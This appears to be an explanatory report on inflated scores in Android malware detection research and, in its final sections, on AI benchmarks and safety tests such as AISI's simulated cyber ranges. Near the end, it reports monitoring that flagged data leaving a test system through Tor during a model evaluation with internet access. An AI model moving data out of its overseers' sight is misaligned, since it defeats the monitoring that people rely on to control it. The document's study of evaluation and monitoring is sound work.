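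Their own experiment gives an estimate of the real malware share, at least for Google's store. The sample drawn without regard to class contained about 0.8% malware, which agrees with Tegegn and Rubin's figure of under 1%. The STAS samples, drawn from the same store, contain more than ten times that share. Keeping all 19,645 malware samples and lowering their share to 0.8% would take a dataset of about 2.5 million apps, which few researchers could process. Recalculating precision for a lower base rate would take much less work, but the published results for these samples are F1 scores, and precision can't be recalculated from those alone. The fault is in the chosen ratio rather than in STAS itself, which lets researchers adjust it.

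### Can wrong scores still rank detectors correctly?

A researcher choosing between two detectors may not care that both scores are too high. Suppose that detector A scores $s_A$, detector B scores a lower $s_B$, and a better test reduces these scores by $l_A$ and $l_B$. Their order stays the same as long as

$$l_A - l_B < s_A - s_B$$

Even a large loss does no harm to a ranking if all detectors share it.

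The best-known example of a stable ranking comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that was the main benchmark for image classifiers in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues gathered new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the main new test set, but their ranking changed little.

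The pattern is clear on an easier version of the new test, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The eleven leading models scored between 94.9% and 96.2% on the original. Each scored 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower on the new photographs, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. The models that swapped places had overlapping margins of error, so the swaps may be due to chance.

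Re-tests of Android detectors have changed their rankings much more. MaMaDroid had the best published scores but the worst of three detectors' scores in TESSERACT, and Alam's contrastive network lost its lead over XGBoost when duplicates were removed. In the market experiment, MalScan ranked first of five detectors on Google's store and fourth on the other markets.

One likely reason is that ImageNet models all learned from the same photographs and process the same kind of input. Android detectors read different parts of an app, so correcting a fault in the benchmark can lower one detector's score much more than another's.

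Averaging over several years seems to make the rankings more consistent, though. In the averages for both APIGraph and Transcendent, HCC is first or tied for first, and RAMDA and MalScan take the last two places in the same order. Only Drebin and DeepDrebin swap places, and the difference between them is too small to interpret. Two tests can therefore rank the detectors in nearly the same order even when their scores differ by 16 to 20 points. The evidence is modest because it covers only five detectors, and the top three are far ahead of the other two.

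### Random seeds and neglected rivals

The order of the detectors can also depend on the seed, the number used to generate a neural network's random starting weights. Alam and colleagues reran HCC, a published detector, with five seeds, updating it every month. Its best and worst runs differed by 10.6 points in average F1 and by 13.9 points in the share of malware missed.

If such runs follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. That suggests a standard deviation of about 4.6 points here, so reporting only the best of five runs would overstate a typical run by about five points. Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. Simple models can vary less from seed to seed, and a support vector machine like Drebin's gave the same result with every seed.

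Alam and colleagues also found that HCC's rank depends on which detectors it is compared with. With monthly updates, 50 new labels a month and no duplicates, XGBoost scored 82.2% on the data with Drebin's features, compared with 73.5% for HCC. On APIGraph the lead was smaller, at 88.7% to 87.1%. XGBoost had done worse in the study that introduced HCC, but that study limited it to at most 100 rounds of adding trees. Alam and colleagues tried up to 400, which helped considerably. Chow's five detectors don't include XGBoost, so HCC's first place among them is weak evidence that the task needs a neural network.

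The time gap between the training and test apps also affected the size of XGBoost's lead over HCC. When Alam and colleagues left a gap of six months, XGBoost led by 11.5 points on the data with Drebin's features. When they added the apps from those six months to the training data, HCC gained 20.9 points and the lead shrank to 2.8. Both tests used the same test apps, had no duplicates, and trained only on apps older than the test apps.

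Others have also found simple models competitive. In *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025) used the dataset on which DetectBERT had scored an F1 of 0.97 and Drebin 0.96, and tested five standard classifiers that DetectBERT's developers hadn't tried. CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, reached 0.98, while a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier matched DetectBERT at 0.97. All three needed much less computing time than DetectBERT.

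A one-point lead shouldn't count for much. Liu and colleagues seem to have ranked features on the whole dataset and then kept the number that gave the best results, which could leak information from the test set. They also couldn't repeat DetectBERT's time-ordered experiment, because its developers hadn't published that split. The result gives little reason to prefer the more complex model on this dataset, but it doesn't show that simple models are better at detecting new malware. In TESSERACT, a neural network remained effective longer than Drebin over two years.

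### Eighteen old methods that still exceed 95%

In *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct evidence against the low re-test scores. They rebuilt 18 detection methods published between 2013 and 2023 and tested them on 124,000 apps, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Most of the methods were still more than 95% accurate, and the best exceeded 98%.

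Some methods scored lower than they had originally. One based on system calls, the requests a running app makes to the operating system, fell from above 99% to about 95%. But a 2013 method that uses API calls reached 96%, slightly above its original figure, though the number of available calls had grown from 1,326 to 134,207. As in Alam's and Liu's work, simple models often did best. Random forests using short sequences of opcodes outperformed neural networks given the opcodes as an image or as text.

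These findings contradict the idea that the old features no longer separate malware from goodware, but they are consistent with TESSERACT, which also found high scores under the usual test conditions. Muzaffar's group used tenfold cross-validation, so the detectors trained on apps from the same period as the test apps. Half of the apps were malware. The goodware came from three app stores (UpToDown, APKMirror and F-Droid), while the malware came from VirusShare and, in an unstated proportion, from those stores. A detector could therefore benefit from having seen later malware families in training and from differences between the sources of the malware and the goodware.

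Test results also depend on the share of apps that are malware. A detector that catches 98% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of goodware has an accuracy of 98% whatever that share is, but its precision falls from 98% when half of the apps are malware to 33% when 1% are.

Muzaffar and colleagues also report standard deviations, usually 0.1 to 0.4 points across the ten folds, and compare the models with statistical tests. That is more careful than much of the earlier work. But the folds are random parts of one collection, so the small deviations show only that another random part would give a similar result. On Transcendent, the standard deviation across years was 6 to 16 points.

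The study is useful for comparing features on recent apps, which was one of its aims. Its broader conclusion, that simple methods can still be an effective basis for malware detection, needs a test on later apps. The comparison between models may not hold on those apps, because TESSERACT found that the choice of split affects which detector looks best.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The same kind of disagreement occurs with language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game, passes the model's moves to the game and controls how much of the history the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day with two different harnesses.

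The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Both headline scores are the best across several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
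|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, partly because there is little room to improve above 97%. A researcher who had used only one harness would therefore have drawn different conclusions about the value of more reasoning and the model's overall ability, depending on which harness it was.

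OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, use the new settings.

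Neither of Astra's scores is wrong in the way that a score from duplicated test apps is. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and the adapter a measure of what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. It is misleading to compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

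Astra still scores far above Sol on the Standard harness, at 62.7%, so the mistake exaggerated its lead without reversing it. If two models were similar in ability, a difference in harness could easily decide which ranked higher. If each company's model ran with its own adapter, the scores would measure the model and adapter together, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

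## Why security researchers were slow to correct the scores

In a 2026 paper, Muzaffar's group tested its 18 detection methods by cross-validation, eleven years after Allix's group had reported that training on randomly chosen malware biases the results. Anyone who knows the apps' dates can avoid this bias by sorting the apps by date before dividing them into training and test sets, so lack of a remedy can't explain the delay. Several other explanations are plausible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

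### Warnings from 2000 to 2025

Researchers were criticizing tests in computer security before Android existed. In 2000, McHugh published a critique of two evaluations of intrusion detectors, conducted in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Chow and colleagues list the data from those evaluations among the artificial datasets that failed because they contained artifacts.

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) extended the criticism to machine learning, again for network intrusions. According to Arp and colleagues, it identified unrealistic baselines and "semantic gaps", meaning roughly that a system trained to find unusual traffic doesn't necessarily find attacks. In 2012, Rossow and colleagues published guidelines for malware experiments that didn't explicitly address machine learning. Pendlebury and colleagues say that neither work identified errors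 in date order and class proportions, or measured how such errors affect a classifier's score. Drebin's ten random splits, published in 2014, therefore didn't break any rule about dates in those two works.

In 2015, researchers extended the warnings to Android. Allix's group examined the dates of the apps. That December, in *Experimental Study with Real-world Data for Android App Security Analysis*, Roy, DeLoach and colleagues asked whether the age of the malware makes results misleading, whether performance falls as the share of malware approaches the real one, and whether poor labels distort the results. They put the real ratio at one malicious app to 100 harmless ones or lower, complained that many existing studies ignored it, and questioned the use of ROC curves for such unequal classes. They also thought test settings differed so much between papers that a fair comparison of the results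 was difficult or even impossible. Their questions covered almost every fault that later re-tests measured.

The warnings about dates had some effect. A year later, MaMaDroid's team ran tests in which the training apps were older than the test apps, and Pendlebury and colleagues describe the team's paper as following the guidelines of Allix's and Miller's groups. But the same paper reports the F1 of 0.99 from a test set with 86% malware, a year after Roy's group had asked about the proportion of malware in test sets. Researchers seem to have adopted only the rule about dates, which was the one that was easy to state.

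TESSERACT stated the rules on dates and proportions together in 2019 and measured the effect of breaking them. Of the 158 detector papers that Tegegn and Rubin reviewed, 111 appeared later, between 2020 and early 2025. Even the critics didn't always follow the rule on dates. Tegegn and Rubin list eight earlier re-tests of Android detectors, and three of them, all published in 2021 or 2022, used only random splits or cross-validation. That can be defensible when a study examines a different fault, and Arp's group said openly that it had ignored dates.

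Arp's group published its general list of faults in 2022 and repeated it in 2024 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. Chow's group added five more factors in 2025.

### How common the faults were

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers on malware, network intrusions, vulnerable code and other subjects, published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. When the reviewers remained unsure, they chose the milder verdict. Their agreement before discussion was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable. The last column shows the share of papers in which they judged a fault to be present throughout, excluding those where it was only partly present.

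| Fault | What goes wrong | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the cases met in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that isn't available in practice (leakage) | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The paper tests only in the laboratory and doesn't discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides something important, such as false alarms | 33% |
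| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper compares its method with too few others, or none | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the classifier itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The paper ignores how rare the target class is when it interprets a score | 10% |

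The percentages add up to 284%, so the average paper had almost three faults throughout. Counting partial cases, every paper had at least three.

Drebin, MaMaDroid and TESSERACT are all among the 30 papers. By this count, even TESSERACT, which set the rules for time-ordered tests, has at least three faults. Leaving out grayware may be one of them, since Arp and colleagues say that researchers must not remove apps with uncertain labels from the test data. Tegegn and Rubin removed such apps in 2026 and described this as a way to avoid wrong labels. Researchers who take evaluation seriously still disagree about some of the rules, which makes it harder to blame others for breaking them.

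Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers because they use machine learning prominently and cover a wide range of topics, so the papers aren't a random sample. Only six are about malware. Arp and colleagues also judged papers from as early as the 2010s by a list completed in 2022.

That objection applies more strongly to the count by Chow and colleagues. They reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets, which 154 of the papers use. Forty of the datasets violated at least three of the group's five recommendations. The two exceptions were the TESSERACT and Transcendent datasets.

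- 33 datasets took no account of the type of date used for sampling.
- Only seven had been used for tests on more than one division of the years.
- More than half mixed apps from different sources.
- None came with an explicit reason for its size, although 17 were large enough by the group's standard.

But Chow and colleagues first stated these recommendations in the same paper, so nobody could have followed them deliberately. One recommendation, a label threshold of 2, is also disputable, and a dataset that uses TESSERACT's threshold of 4 violates it. The figure of 40 out of 42 shows how far existing data are from the group's ideal, but it is weak evidence that researchers ignored warnings.

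Tegegn and Rubin's count of datasets is better evidence that researchers were slow. The Drebin malware, collected between 2010 and 2012, appears in 37% of the 158 papers, and the older Genome collection in 22%. Some of those papers appeared when the data were new, but at least 11 must have used the Drebin malware in 2020 or later, when it was more than seven years old. About 58 papers used it, and only 47 of the 158 appeared before 2020. The true number is probably much higher than 11, since the 47 earlier papers are unlikely to have all used it.

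### Did researchers know about the faults?

Pendlebury and colleagues say the faults were so common partly because the sources of bias were "not common knowledge". Arp and colleagues also suspect a lack of awareness, because the papers they examined discussed only 22% of their own faults. But they acknowledge that authors may know of a fault and prefer not to mention it.

They also asked the 135 authors they could contact, and 49 replied, who had written 13 of the 30 papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the faults, and they named 2.8 on average. All but one said the study helped to raise awareness. Authors and reviewers agreed on the specific faults 63% of the time on average.

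The replies suggest that researchers knew some faults better than others. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and 46% thought it easy to avoid. For unsuitable performance measures, the figures were 69% and 62%. If a fault is both well known and easy to avoid, ignorance can't be the main reason it persists. By contrast, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that leakage is easy to avoid, which Arp and colleagues take as a sign that researchers don't yet share an understanding of it.

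Of the 49 authors in the survey, 46 had already read the study's explanation of the faults, so their answers may not reflect what they knew when they designed their experiments. Authors who were annoyed by the criticism may also have been less likely to reply.

MaMaDroid's team knew the rule that training apps must be older than test apps, and applied it in some experiments. The team could not have known TESSERACT's second rule, that malware and goodware must come from the same period, because nobody had stated it. Ignorance therefore explains the faults that nobody had yet described well, and it is probably the main explanation for the ten years or so before 2019. It explains much less about papers written after TESSERACT appeared at one of the field's four leading conferences.

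### The price of an honest score

Pendlebury and colleagues' other reason is that accounting for time complicates an evaluation and prevents comparison with other work on the usual headline measures. A team that trains on old apps and tests on new ones may get an F1 of 0.6, while rival papers report 0.95. Readers who don't look closely will think the team's detector is worse.

A team can avoid this problem by running its rivals on the same apps, since the harder test will normally lower their scores as well. Tegegn and Rubin's review shows how often researchers do so:

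| Comparison in the paper | Share of 158 papers |
|---|---|
| Runs at least one existing detector | 60% |
| Compares only different algorithms on its own features | 23% |
| Reports its results without any comparison | 12% |
| Compares with figures copied from other papers | 5% |

Only 5% of papers rely on figures copied from earlier work, so direct comparison with inflated scores can't have been a problem for most teams. But another 35% don't test any existing detector on the same apps. Readers can judge those results only against published scores, so a realistic test would put a team at a disadvantage by lowering its score.

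The idea that this fear influenced anyone's choice of test is conjecture. MaMaDroid's abstract is weak evidence against it. The abstract reports both the "up to 99%" accuracy and how far the scores fell within two years. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the team didn't have to rely on the lower scores alone.

Researchers may also keep using old datasets such as Drebin because they want comparable results, but testing on the same malware often fails to provide them. Tegegn and Rubin describe the Drebin dataset as 5,560 malware samples, so two teams that use it can still choose different goodware. If the goodware is recent, a detector can score higher by telling old apps from new ones. Even when two teams use the same source, such as AndroZoo, they usually draw different samples from it. Researchers who reused old data therefore often accepted its faults without getting comparable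 results.

### Scarce apps and late labels

Good data were hard to get at first, as Roy and colleagues describe in their account of the situation in 2015. Google's store offered more than 1.4 million free apps but no interface for downloading them in bulk. Researchers relied on crawlers, programs that collect apps automatically, and the resulting collections often lacked the newest apps. The malware archives also contained harmless apps, Windows programs and even blank apps. One published system sometimes needed more than 24 hours to analyze a single app.

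No one knew what share of a test set should be malware, either. In Roy's data, at least one antivirus engine flagged about 20% of the apps from Google's store. Google's security report for 2014 put harmful apps at 0.1%. A researcher at the time could have defended any figure between the two. But neither figure supports a test set that is mostly malware, so uncertainty about the base rate can't excuse the most extreme cases.

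Even without AndroZoo, Roy's group assembled about 855,000 harmless apps and 247,000 malicious or adware apps. A persistent team could therefore test the effects of class proportions and label quality in 2015. Measuring how accuracy decayed over several years was harder, because most of Roy's harmless apps came from a collection made in October 2014, while TESSERACT needed at least 1,000 dated apps for nearly every month from 2014 to 2016. Critics are right that AndroZoo made this measurement practical.

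Computing time remained a constraint even then. AndroZoo's apps filled more than 50 terabytes in early 2019, and Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting features from all of them would take up to three years on their servers. They used about 130,000 apps instead.

Antivirus labels cause a further delay because they take about a year to settle. A test that trains on one year of apps and evaluates on the next two therefore needs about four years from the first app to the last reliable label. This is a good reason for a dataset to end a year or two before the paper appears. TESSERACT's data end in December 2016, partly because AndroZoo lacked most of the VirusTotal results for later apps. Recent malware is still scarce in AndroZoo. When Tegegn and Rubin collected their data in 2025, they found fewer than 100 malware apps for each year from 2024 on, after removing duplicates.

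A scarcity of apps can explain the small, old or badly mixed collections used before about 2016, but not why a researcher with several years of dated apps from AndroZoo would split them at random. Sorting by date requires no additional apps, and removing some malware from the test set leaves fewer apps to test.

### Detectors that nobody else can run

Re-testing a detector requires a working copy of it. Tegegn and Rubin found public code, including versions written by third parties, for only 27 of the 158 detectors. They set aside two that need to run the apps. Fifteen of the other 25 wouldn't work without substantial re-engineering. That left ten of the 158, or 6%, ready to test.

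Two earlier studies describe the same difficulty. Daoudi and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce five published Android detectors and discussed how much guesswork this can take when a paper omits details. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 750 machine learning papers from the leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Some of these conferences had introduced committees to check authors' code and data. Papers were not significantly more likely to provide code and data afterwards, but the material that had passed a check worked more often.

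Missing code slowed correction, since every re-test had to begin with months of rebuilding a detector or a search for one that ran, but correction was still possible. Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt Drebin from the description in its paper and used the MaMaDroid team's own program. Researchers compare new detectors with these two most often, so the most influential scores could have been checked all along.

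The shortage has also limited which scores researchers can check for inflation. Seven of the eight earlier re-tests in Tegegn and Rubin's list include Drebin. Its developers described their method well, so critics have been able to scrutinize its results for years. Nobody can do the same for most of the 131 detectors without public code, and their scores may be more inflated than Drebin's or less. A researcher who worried only about reputation would have a reason to keep the code private, although there is no evidence that anyone did so for that reason.

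### Reviewers and users

Many people suspect that reviewers prefer papers with high scores. Even a moderate preference would have a large effect. Suppose reviewers receive 100 papers that use an easy test and report high scores, and 100 that use a realistic test and report lower scores. If they accept 30 from the first group and 10 from the second, three quarters of the published papers will have used the easy test, even though no one cheated.

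The acceptance rates in that example are invented, and the preference is conjecture. Published papers alone can't confirm it, because a test would also need the rejected papers and the reviewers' comments. The published papers do show that reviewers didn't insist on good tests. Tegegn and Rubin searched only highly ranked conferences and journals, and 40% of the papers they found don't run any existing detector for comparison.

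Reviewers also can't object to a fault if the paper leaves out the details that would reveal it. Arp and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a paper had a particular fault because the paper didn't say how the team had chosen its settings, divided its data or tried to explain the model's decisions. Reviewers at the leading conferences also accepted papers that criticized such faults. TESSERACT and Arp's study both appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four conferences whose papers Arp's group examined.

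The detectors' lack of practical use may have mattered as much as peer review. If an app store relied on a detector that raised hundreds of false alarms a day, its staff would soon complain, but academic detectors are rarely used this way. Sommer and Paxson noted in 2010 that companies seldom used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. In Arp's survey, 92% of respondents agreed that security papers frequently evaluate their systems only in the laboratory. Privacy and ethical concerns can rule out testing elsewhere, and companies keep their own data confidential.

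But practical use would probably have corrected expectations about false alarms long before it showed how fast detectors become outdated. In TESSERACT, the ageing detectors' errors were mostly missed malware, which nobody notices until another engine finds it. There is no group of widely used academic detectors to compare with the others, so the explanation that lack of use delayed the correction remains plausible but untested.

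Of the proposed causes, ignorance of the problem has the best support for the period before 2019, though missing code and early data shortages certainly added to the delay. The evidence for the years since is thinner, but the most likely explanation is that researchers faced no penalty for using an easy test, while a realistic one took more work and produced a lower score.

### The critics had built some of the detectors

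The field partly corrected itself, and much of the criticism came from within it. Drebin's first and last authors helped write the list of ten faults and examined their own detector along with the others. Pendlebury and colleagues wrote that Android classifiers "including our own work" had not been evaluated in realistic settings. Chow's group also includes Drebin's first author and two of the researchers behind TESSERACT.

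Scientists don't often publish evidence against their own best-known results, and these researchers deserve credit for doing so. But a few overlapping teams wrote many of the warnings. The field may have depended on the persistence of perhaps a dozen people, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. The main findings don't rest on this group alone, because Tegegn and Rubin in Vancouver, Roy's group in the United States and Allix's in Luxembourg separately reached compatible conclusions.

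Time-ordered tests also spread. APIGraph and Transcendent built their collections to meet TESSERACT's rules, and the large datasets of 2025 and 2026 were built mainly to provide apps in date order. Chow and colleagues say information about time has become "an essential consideration" in building realistic datasets. It is uncertain how widely ordinary detector papers use such tests. Tegegn and Rubin recorded each paper's features, model, baselines and data, but their published counts don't include the number of papers that split their apps by date.

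### The same faults with language models

Security researchers began to use large language models in earnest shortly after Arp's study appeared, so they had a chance to start with better habits. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked whether they had, by looking for nine faults in all 72 relevant papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Arp and two other members of the 2022 group took part in the study. Some of the 72 papers use language models for security tasks, such as finding vulnerable code, and others study attacks on the models themselves.

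Every paper had at least one of the faults, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults they contained, compared with 22% in Arp's study. The two studies used different lists of faults and chose papers differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that standards fell, but it gives no sign of improvement either.

Three of the nine faults are familiar: leakage, wrong labels and shortcuts. Leakage was one of five faults that each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data, and F1 rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the share of leaked data, as the formula for duplicates predicts.

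Researchers who use language models also repeat an old mistake on a larger scale. These models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and researchers often cut off the rest. Arp's group had criticized VulDeePecker, the neural network for finding vulnerable code, for cutting every piece of code to 50 symbols, which can remove information needed to tell whether the code is safe. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens (words or parts of words), a common limit, and 29% are longer than 1,024. A model may therefore have to classify a function without the part that makes it vulnerable.

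Other faults hardly existed before large language models. A name such as ChatGPT can refer to several versions of a model, and the company may change the version without much notice. If a paper gives only the name, other researchers cannot repeat its experiment. Some papers also test one model and draw conclusions about others of a different size or from a different company.

So the pattern has repeated only in part. Nobody could have expected papers from 2023 to follow advice about model versions that was published in 2025. Leakage is the clearest repetition, but it is harder to rule out now because the developers of many language models don't disclose their training data. Evertz and colleagues therefore also counted leakage when it was only likely, for instance when a test set had been online before the model's training data were collected. Most authors who couldn't rule out such leakage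 didn't say so, although they could have.

### Why some AI benchmarks fell faster

Android researchers were still using the Drebin malware more than seven years after it was collected. OpenAI, by contrast, released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and published its case against the benchmark in February 2026. That July, it also gave up on SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. Epoch AI announced the errors in FrontierMath in May 2026 and issued a corrected version the next month.

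One difference is that these benchmarks had an owner or a powerful sponsor. Epoch could correct FrontierMath's problems in one place, and most people who wanted to use the benchmark would get the new version. No one can correct the shuffling of apps that way, because Android researchers don't share a single dataset. Chow's group counted 42 datasets, and researchers often draw new samples even from the same archive, so every team has to make the correction itself.

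Researchers were probably also slow to correct the Android scores because the main faults raised them. A researcher who gets 0.99 has little reason to investigate, and MaMaDroid's team, for example, checked labels only where they had lowered its detector's score. Most of the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, made correct programs fail, which lowered developers' scores and gave them a reason to look for the cause. OpenAI reported contamination, which raises scores, only after unfair tests had caused problems with the benchmark.

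Money and tools also helped. OpenAI could pay several engineers to review each suspicious problem, and both OpenAI and Epoch, a research institute, used AI systems to search for errors. A university team that re-tests detectors has to rebuild them first and can expect little reward beyond a paper.

These examples are favourable, however, because they involve famous benchmarks that leading companies cared about, and the comparison omits flawed benchmarks that nobody has audited.

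TESSERACT's first version appeared in 2018, four years after Drebin, while OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came about two years after that benchmark's release. The Android field therefore took only about two years longer to produce a thorough public correction. Its longer delay came afterwards, while other researchers kept using the old tests. For SWE-bench Verified, the period after the correction began only in February 2026, and others can still report new scores on it despite OpenAI's decision.

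## AI safety tests: which faults recur and where the comparison fails

Developers use benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified to show what a model can do. They use safety tests mostly to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, or that it won't behave badly in use, for instance by deceiving its users.

OpenAI's rules for its own models show how broad a claim about ability can be. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, because its results in preliminary tests were so strong.

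Ruling out an ability is harder than demonstrating one. A single success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, while a failure shows only that one attempt didn't work. If a model fails in all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 12 failures in 12 attempts, this gives 22%. An attacker with a 22% chance of success per attempt would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

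### What a false reassurance costs

An inflated F1 score in a paper on malware detection wastes other researchers' time but seldom harms phone owners, because app stores rarely use academic detectors. An AI developer who trusts a mistaken safety test, however, may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

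Suppose a share $p$ of new models has some dangerous ability, and a test misses a share $m$ of those models but never fails a harmless one. The probability that a model which passes is dangerous after all is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model has a prior probability $p = 0.2$ of being dangerous, and the test misses a dangerous model with probability $m = 0.3$ but always passes a safe one. A model that passes then has a 7% chance of being dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model unprotected does 100 times as much damage as adding unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 1%. The developer could justify omitting them only if the test missed no more than about 4% of dangerous models. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when the possible harm is large.

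Unnecessary safeguards do have a cost, as the chemists whose questions Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged would confirm.

### Simulated networks and defended ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well language models can attack computer networks. It runs these tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

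In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the same post, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, little of the defensive software that real networks often have, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

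Arp's group counts a laboratory test with such limits as a fault only if the paper doesn't discuss them. AISI discusses them and so avoids the fault, but readers can still introduce it by quoting the 3 in 10 figure without the conditions.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a security company helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems, starting without login details.

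| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No |
| Defensive software | Little or none | Automatic protection on the computers |
| Security staff | None | None |
| Runs solved | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version of it 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

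Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so chance isn't a serious worry here, but the test conditions are. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise".

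According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test may well be realistic enough for a company with a network that is less secure than Zero Energy and that nobody monitors.

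The models changed along with the network between the two ranges, so the rise in scores can't be read as the reverse of the TESSERACT result, with more realistic conditions producing higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that Zero Energy is hard. To measure how much the defences matter, AISI would have to run one model on the same network with and without them, much as Pendlebury's group ran one detector on differently divided data.

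The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions of its models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results therefore don't reflect public use. Leaving the safeguards out is the right choice for a claim about ability, since safeguards can fail. The results may also show what anyone will soon be able to run, because in July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, which people can download and modify, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in its cyber tests.

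More realistic tests can be dangerous. In some tests, AISI gives models internet access because a human attacker would have it, though the Zero Energy runs had none. In July 2026, during an evaluation with internet access, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Researchers who re-tested Android detectors didn't have to choose between realism and safety, because using a more realistic mix of apps doesn't put anyone at risk.

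### Good answers and failed experiments

Tests of biological knowledge raise a different question of realism. Companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people produce a dangerous virus, and have measured this partly with written questions. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On AISI's private biology questions, a model had already outscored people with doctorates in 2024.

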